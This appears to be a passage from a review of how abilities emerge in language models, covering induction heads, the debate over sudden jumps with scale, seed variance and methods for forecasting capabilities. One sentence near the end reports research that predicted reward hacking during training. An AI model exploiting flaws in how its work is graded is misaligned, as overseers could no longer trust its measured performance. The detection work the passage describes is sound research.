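Parity is hard to learn gradually. A rough guess about a reviewer's opinion lowers the loss a little, but a network that has found two of the three relevant bits still can't predict the answer better than a coin flip, because the missing bit is as likely to change the answer as not. There are 560 possible sets of three, and the network gets little indication that it is close to the right one. In a one-layer transformer with eight heads, the total loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops, and the network learned one row of *A* at each drop. During one drop, two heads that had been spreading their attention almost evenly both concentrated on the relevant bits. Different seeds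 learned the rows in different orders.

The researchers then added a multiple of *A* to every head's attention scores, which pushed attention towards the right bits from the start. Learning became smooth and almost immediate. With eight relevant bits per output instead of three, the ordinary network had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the modified one finished learning in under 1,000. Once a head attends equally to three relevant bits, its output depends only on how many of them are 1. The rest of the network just has to learn which of the four possible counts are odd.

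The effect of the number of relevant bits fits this explanation. With 16 inputs, tasks with about eight relevant bits were hardest. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16, but only one way to choose all 16. With 32 inputs, the network learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all 32.

Input length alone could also prevent learning. In another task, each cell in a row took a new colour that depended only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The plateau grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers directed attention to the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at any length.

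More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find it. This could be why larger language models acquire abilities sooner. But size doesn't always help. Extra layers made the parity task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it.

### How far the findings extend

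The early jump in copying is the most general of these results. Olsson and colleagues saw it in transformers of many sizes, provided they had more than one layer, and it also occurred when they trained some of the small models on different text. Grokking is well understood only in small networks that train repeatedly on a few thousand simple problems. Language models learn many skills at once, and no one has fully described the mechanism behind most of them.

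The evidence for an attention bottleneck falls somewhere in between. Baherwani and colleagues tested real language models, but only on elementary tasks and with at most 410 million parameters. In their artificial tasks, the right positions were also fixed in advance. An induction head has to find the right position from the content of the text, and they acknowledge that patterns of this kind may develop differently. Gopalani and Hu found two features of their plateaus early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, another open language model. The outputs were very repetitive, and the models' internal representations of different tokens were nearly the same apart from scale. This suggests that language models go through something similar, but not that later and more complex abilities also appear only once an attention pattern has formed.

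Tracking how more complex abilities develop would require methods that don't depend on months of manual analysis. Musat and colleagues developed a theory in which a handful of numbers can describe how an attention-only transformer learns tasks such as copying. Each number measures one basic operation, such as shifting back by one position, so researchers can use these numbers to detect automatically which mechanism a network has learned. Musat and colleagues proved that if a network's weights fit this description at the start of training, they will fit it throughout. For other starting weights, there is only experimental evidence that training produces weights that fit the description.

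## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Large language models can do many things that smaller ones can't, but it is hard to tell how suddenly these abilities appear as models grow. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described it as contested in October 2026. They disagree about jumps between models of different sizes, not jumps during the training of one model, such as the early jump in copying.

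### The first evidence

Wei and colleagues applied their definition to results from five families of language model. These are the smallest models that clearly beat chance on some of the tests, with the number of arithmetic operations used to train them:

| Test | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
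| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU covers 57 subjects and has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better on average.

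Results on the word-meaning test had already misled researchers. GPT-3 failed the test at every size, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, later passed the test because it was larger.

Many other examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many researchers. On one of its arithmetic tests, GPT-3's score began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations and LaMDA's at about 10²³. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which ones improved suddenly. Relatively few of the arithmetic tasks did, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples.

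The models in these families were far apart in size. Gopher's largest version took about 43 times as much computation to train as the next largest in the comparison. A score could rise gradually across such a gap and still look like a jump on a graph.

BIG-bench's creators proposed two scores for describing the shape of a curve. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the results of a model family from smallest to largest, and let *I* be the difference between the best and worst result (negative if the best comes from a smaller model than the worst). Then

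$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, which gives a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 8.5. If the same total rise came in three equal steps, both measures would be 3. A jump raises breakthroughness because that measure divides the total rise by the median step, which doesn't depend on the size of the largest step.

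However, breakthroughness depends heavily on small differences between models that are all failing. If the first three results were 5%, 6% and 8%, breakthroughness would be 42.5 instead of 8.5. People can also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a periodic table task as one of BIG-bench's sudden breakthroughs, but Wei and colleagues had listed it among the tasks that improved smoothly.

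### The mirage argument

BIG-bench's creators noticed that abrupt rises tended to disappear when they gave partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this observation into a general explanation of the abrupt rises.

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

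| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but raises the score by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and raises it by about 80 points.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*. Since the probability of the right token is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the accuracy is

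$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L = \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)$$

where *c* and $\alpha$ are constants and $\alpha$ is negative. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for model size, this curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though nothing in the formula jumps. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't really independent.

A small test can make an ability's appearance look more sudden. If a model gets one answer in a thousand right, it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

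Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.49 leaves the score at zero, but raising it to 0.51 earns full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended the Brier score instead, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer. It falls from 0.81 to 0.26 and then to 0.24, so the large improvement changes the score much more than the small one does.

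They tested their explanation in three ways.

They tested four versions of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy appeared to jump as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct them, and the improvement looked gradual. When they used more test problems, even the small models did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as $p^L$ predicts.

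Schaeffer and colleagues scored published BIG-bench results for breakthroughness, a measure of how sharply performance jumps with scale, which they called the emergence score. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all the results used those metrics. The researchers also rescored LaMDA on several multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

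Researchers deliberately created apparent jumps in the abilities of small image networks by changing how they scored them. In networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly with size when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

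The vision experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this, and didn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. Their GPT-3 evidence is also thin. They had only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it is hard to tell whether the curve is smooth or abrupt.

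Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. In 2022 they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks, and it fell even in models whose scores were near chance. This fits the mirage explanation. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where scores rose sharply. They also tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained.

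Some of those metrics are less gradual than they seem. BLEU, for example, compares runs of up to four words, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. So a jump that appears when answers are scored with BLEU could still come from the scoring.

### Thresholds in the loss

Parameter count is a poor predictor of when an ability will appear. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks that the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, though both were more than twice its size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared models by their pretraining loss.

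Researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them after about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size and however much text they were trained on.

Scores on eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems.

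To test whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argued that this was not real progress on the task.

Their argument is easy to check. For a question with several options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, and lower is better. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A is right a quarter of the time and has an average score of 1.5. One that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores

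$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

Neither model's answers depend on the question, but the second model has half the error. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Du and colleagues applied this to the four LaMDA tasks where the jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. They had to assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options, so this reply is plausible but not certain.

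Loss on the correct answer can mislead for a similar reason. As a model gets better at writing exam-style text, the right and wrong options can both become more probable. Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged at a certain scale, and that accuracy rose substantially when they did.

The evidence for a threshold at 2.2 is limited because only the three larger models ever crossed it. The 28 small models were all still near chance on the four harder tests at the end of training. Du and colleagues didn't apply continuous measures to the maths problems, where exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokens, since losses on different datasets aren't directly comparable. Even on MMLU, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping once they started to rise.

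### Was the mirage test too strict?

Berti and colleagues criticised several choices in the mirage paper. They argued that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

They also objected to the graph that showed small improvements in accuracy on a logarithmic scale, because such a scale can make the curve look smooth even when accuracy rises from less than 10% to nearly 100%. And they thought an emergence score of 100 was too high a threshold for counting a result as a jump, and suggested 20 instead. But their own example of a jump, the series 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, scores 8.5, which is below both thresholds.

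The objection about digits is fair if the question is whether a model is useful for arithmetic. But the mirage argument was about whether a gradual change lay behind the scores, and counting wrong tokens is a reasonable way to look for one. The point about the graph seems to me a valid criticism of the word "evaporate", which Schaeffer and colleagues used for the jumps, though their formula does predict a steep rise in accuracy.

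Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gu and others that doesn't depend on a test score. Gu's team mixed artificial biographies into a large collection of web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the model memorised almost none of their facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure.

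The same review covers a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and every benchmark showed continuous trends with size, some of them wavy. But these models came from many developers who used different data. If each model family improved suddenly at a different size, combining them would produce a smooth average, so this result doesn't rule out jumps within a family.

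### When two training runs disagree

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if researchers trained the same model hundreds of times, changing only the random seed.

Their main task was addition. They trained small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they had the networks write the answer backwards, as people do when they add by hand, and gave them hints for lining up the digits. They varied the number of layers and the width separately, and trained 200 networks at each size.

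The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs fell into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As the networks grew, more runs landed in the high-accuracy cluster, so the most common result jumped at a certain size while the average rose more smoothly.

A made-up example shows how this could produce different graphs from the same process. Suppose a training run scores either 0% or 90%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see a single clean jump from 0% to 90% about 54% of the time. About 39% of the time, the score will drop at some point, and the researcher may conclude that a larger model lost the ability.

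Zhao and colleagues found this kind of variety in a second task, counting from one number to another. They trained 250 networks of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. As size increased, the results for one seed looked like a sudden breakthrough, while those for another rose almost in a straight line. Using the same seed for every size doesn't remove this variation, because the starting weights of a small network have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one. Over part of the size range, wider networks had a lower average score because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better.

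They then repeated the test for a mirage. Exact-match accuracy could have created the two clusters, so they replaced it with a continuous error score:

$$\text{error} = \text{average over answers of } \max_i \, \text{loss}(\text{token } i)$$

This metric scores each answer by the loss on the token the network predicted worst. A small change in the network's probabilities changes the score only a little, so the metric has no cut-off that could create a gap. The clusters still appeared with this metric.

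Although some features of the distribution changed gradually, the high cluster appeared abruptly when networks reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads, which the researchers take to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger than this, so a single series of runs can give a misleading estimate of how large a model has to be.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU they started with existing models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

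When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored almost zero, far worse than guessing, because they didn't give a valid answer. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently at 10%.

The split also showed up in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test confirmed that the distribution of these losses had more than one peak (p < 0.001). Sometimes the loss showed clusters among the poor runs that were not visible in accuracy. The distribution of ordinary training loss had only one smooth peak, so it gave no sign that the runs were turning out differently.

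This experiment is less natural than the one on addition, because the researchers damaged a finished model and then trained it on questions like those in the test. The runs in the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format of a multiple-choice answer, which is a much smaller thing than knowing law or chemistry.

A third experiment, on grammar, trained small transformers with 80 random seeds for each setting. They had to turn sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule moves the first "does" or "doesn't" and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules worked on all the questions in the training data. Networks with three layers were right about 70% of the time. Networks with six layers were more consistent, but not always correct, since most were right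 every time and some followed the wrong rule every time.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps are real for individual runs, while the probability of success often changes gradually. This agrees with Baherwani and colleagues' work on attention patterns, in which the same ability appeared at very different times in ten runs of the same model. Nobody has established that the published jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM have the same cause, because that would take many runs at those sizes.

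### A smooth curve made of small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation for why the overall loss falls smoothly even if individual abilities jump. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, and a model has either learned it or not.

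The theory assumes that quanta, like words, follow a Zipfian distribution, so the *k*th most useful one matters for a share of tokens

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose the loss on those tokens is *b* before the model learns the quantum and *a* afterwards. If training picks up the most useful quanta first, the average loss after *n* of them is

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

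where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the model, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law with *a* as its floor.

For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. With that value, the 1,001st quantum matters for only about one token in 22,000, so a model could learn it all at once and the average loss would barely change.

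They checked that the mechanism works by building an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each task asked for the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and some tasks were much more common than others. As the networks or the training set grew, the loss on each task dropped rather suddenly, roughly in order of how common the task was. The average loss over all 500 tasks followed a power law.

The pattern was less clear in real text, where the researchers measured loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens, loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They call the first kind monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and the second polygenic. In their account, a test will show a jump if it depends on one quantum, or on several that models learn at about the same size, and steady progress if it depends on quanta that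 are widely spread in the ranking.

They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. The tokens in one group continued numbered sequences. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the difference is within the measurement's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

This doesn't show that everything a language model learns comes in separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues call that probably their riskiest assumption, and accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Their model also treats quanta as independent, although many skills build on others. And because they did only one training run per model size, some of the sharp drops in loss on single tokens could have been luck, a problem Zhao and colleagues later studied.

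### Which jumps survive

The case for a sudden change in the model itself is weakest for GPT-3's arithmetic. Exact-match scores rose steeply, but a gradual fall in errors per digit is enough to explain the rise. The steep rise can still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want from a model.

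For MMLU, the long flat stretch remains even when researchers measure the probability of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. This supports the view that performance improves gradually once the loss falls below a threshold.

The strongest evidence for real jumps comes from individual runs of small networks, which still fall into two clusters when measured by a continuous loss. The thresholds for memorising biographies also appear in the loss. But the average over many runs can rise smoothly even when each run either succeeds or fails, and the average loss over broad text does not show either kind of change.

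Developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, so a published jump in ability between two large models is hard to interpret. The larger model may have crossed a threshold, the scoring may have exaggerated a gradual improvement, or the training run may have been lucky.

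## Can an ability be forecast before the model is trained?

Developers can forecast a large model's loss quite accurately before they train it, but forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it barely changes when performance on a single task does. In one of their examples, a series of Google models improved very little at writing programs as model size grew about a hundredfold. The share of working programs then rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

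Since then, researchers have become better at forecasting scores on particular tests. That doesn't help with abilities nobody has thought to test.

### From computation to loss to score

Researchers usually make this forecast in two steps. They first predict the loss with a scaling law fitted to a series of small models. They then fit a second curve, often S-shaped, that converts loss into a test score. Some use the log-probability of the correct answers instead of the overall loss. Meta did this for Llama 3, according to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

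Errors in the first step carry over into the second. Suppose a score rises from 30% to 60% as the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. An error of 0.02 in the forecast loss shifts the forecast score by 6 points, before counting any error in the second curve.

The first step can also go wrong when the models are very small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Small models are so sensitive to their settings that poor choices can hide the trend.

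In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the source of error in the second step. The group, which included the researchers behind the mirage argument, tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the models' scores correlated with the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. It was above 0.75 for only about 40% when the score was the correct answer's probability relative to the other options. The correlation weakened further when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

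Multiple-choice accuracy and the Brier score are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three other options get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets 0.6 and the others get 0, it answers incorrectly. The wrong options average 0.2 in both cases, so a forecast of that average isn't enough to predict whether the model answers correctly, and the resulting errors don't cancel out over many questions.

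Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually both become more probable as computation increases, so it might be possible to forecast the probability of each wrong option separately. But for the same probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating a trend that has already begun

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted its results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The formula was

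$$-\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where *C* is the computation, $\alpha$ and *k* are fitted constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. With enough attempts, researchers can measure progress even in small models that almost always fail.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method can't forecast results on problems that the small models never solve.

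Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, also skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to computation:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in computation raises a score from 25% to 50%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 71%. The researchers used models of up to 17 billion parameters. On twelve tests, they forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used for fitting, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers excluded results less than 5 points above chance from the fit as too noisy, so this method also works only once an ability has begun to show.

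A formula can fit existing results well and still forecast badly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted GSM8K pass rates in a similar way. Treating parameters and training tokens separately gave a closer fit than total computation did, but the error was still comparatively large for the model trained with the most computation, where accuracy matters for a forecast.

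### When every available model fails

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case where all existing models perform at chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task let weaker models start to do it, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They measured this effect and extrapolated it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict when models could do the task without fine-tuning.

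They assumed that the score stays flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls to a threshold *E*, then rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0), \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The other letters are fitted constants. Setting *D* to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with the results of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same family. On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could forecast the threshold using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. For a test of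 common sense and one of grammar, they needed models trained with about half. These forecasts therefore extend over a factor of about two to four in computation, much less than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast.

They also made a forecast they couldn't check. The largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters) solved only 0.16% of problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast threshold was only 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to well over a hundred billion parameters, so their standard for a successful forecast was fairly loose.

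Another approach is to test how well a model predicts an expert's solution, which it may do fairly accurately even if it can't solve the problem itself. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran models over written solutions and recorded, for example, how often the next token was among the model's five most likely choices. They averaged each of ten such measurements in eight ways, which gave them 80 "proxy metrics" to choose from.

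They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They used the first 80,000 training steps to forecast the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on computation. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, so much of its advantage came from avoiding very large errors. All the forecasts were for later points in one model's training.

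Small models can also help developers choose training data for a larger one. Patel and colleagues used a proxy metric on very small models to rank 25 datasets by how well a billion-parameter model would do after training on each. They picked the better dataset in more than 85% of pairs. But they didn't use small models to forecast the larger model's actual scores, and they didn't forecast future scores on hard reasoning tests, where early accuracy gives little information.

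### Using models that already exist

Training a series of models is expensive, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 public models from 21 families instead. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming mostly rose and fell together. A single combined score explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three combined scores explained about 97%.

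Let *S* stand for these three scores. Within a model family *f*, they rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, and an S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts them into a score on some other task:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{task score} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top}S + \alpha)$$

Model families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation, but the second formula is the same for all of them. Researchers can therefore combine dozens of models in one graph, whereas a single family might have only three to five.

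Ruan and colleagues fitted the second formula to the weaker models and tested it on the stronger ones. It gave accurate forecasts for several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts remained accurate when they checked them four months later against 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers could also predict GPT-4's scores on agent tests from weaker models' results.

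However, the stronger models had already been trained when the researchers made these checks. They used each model's scores on standard tests in the formula to predict its score on another test. For a model that doesn't exist yet, they would first have to estimate the standard test scores from the planned computation, so the forecast would again take two steps.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the results of open models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

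Most of these methods forecast the results of pretraining, but developers usually train their models further before release. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that 98% of finished models with a given amount of pretraining computation don't exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, that score was about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult maths problems.

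The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On maths, the boundary kept rising. Most boundaries were therefore stable over time, but the researchers compared periods only over the range of computation that both covered, so the result doesn't show whether the boundaries extend to larger models. A new training method could also push scores above the boundary.

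### Forecasts for a single training run

A forecast based on model size can't account for the differences in timing that Baherwani and colleagues found between random seeds. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when each run would acquire an ability by watching for an early sign inside the network.

In 30 two-layer transformers that Howe trained with different seeds, the formation of a previous-token head was an early sign that the model would learn to copy repeated sequences. Copying depends on induction heads, which form after the previous-token head. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, in almost exactly the same order as their previous-token heads had formed (a rank correlation of 0.977). The sign typically appeared 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. A cut-off on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only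 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

Howe then applied the rule, without further changes, to new networks. The forecast interval was correct for all ten runs of a wider network, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Howe next tried to fool the rule with a language in which the previous token is useful even without copying. Ten networks that had no way of learning to copy still formed previous-token heads, so the rule raised a false alarm for every one. It raised no false alarms when it also required some early improvement in copying.

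The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when the learning rate or batch size changed. A proportional rule, in which copying appears at about 1.19 times the step number of the first sign, worked in five new runs with a different learning rate.

This forecast was made during training and was possible only because earlier research had worked out how induction heads form. For most abilities, nobody knows what to watch for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes similar attempts to predict unwanted behaviour. In one, measurements taken during training predicted later reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Given one run that later developed the behaviour and one that didn't, the method gave the first a higher risk score 82% of the time.

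### Scores that don't follow a trend

Many test scores don't follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped in a way that would be hard to extrapolate.

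Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up their tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which gave the models more answer options and differed in other details. Another test seemed to show no trend because the models' losses were too similar. The 39% figure could therefore rise with better methods, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't contradict the good results at Apple, where researchers trained all their models in a consistent way and excluded scores near chance from the fit.

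The trend in smaller models is sometimes misleading. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. Researchers call a fall followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling.

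### Abilities nobody has a test for

All of these methods can forecast only abilities that someone has already chosen to measure, and even perfect accuracy would not change that. OpenAI used a set of programming problems, Snell and colleagues used examples for fine-tuning, and Patel and colleagues used written solutions.

Ganguli and colleagues treated unknown abilities as a separate problem from sudden jumps. People can type anything into a general model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone enters a prompt that brings it out. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

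The researchers also tried using language models to make recommendations, which specialised systems usually do. They were surprised that larger models did this better, with almost no extra work. The trend was easy to measure once the researchers had thought of the test, but they could not have got the idea from the loss curve.

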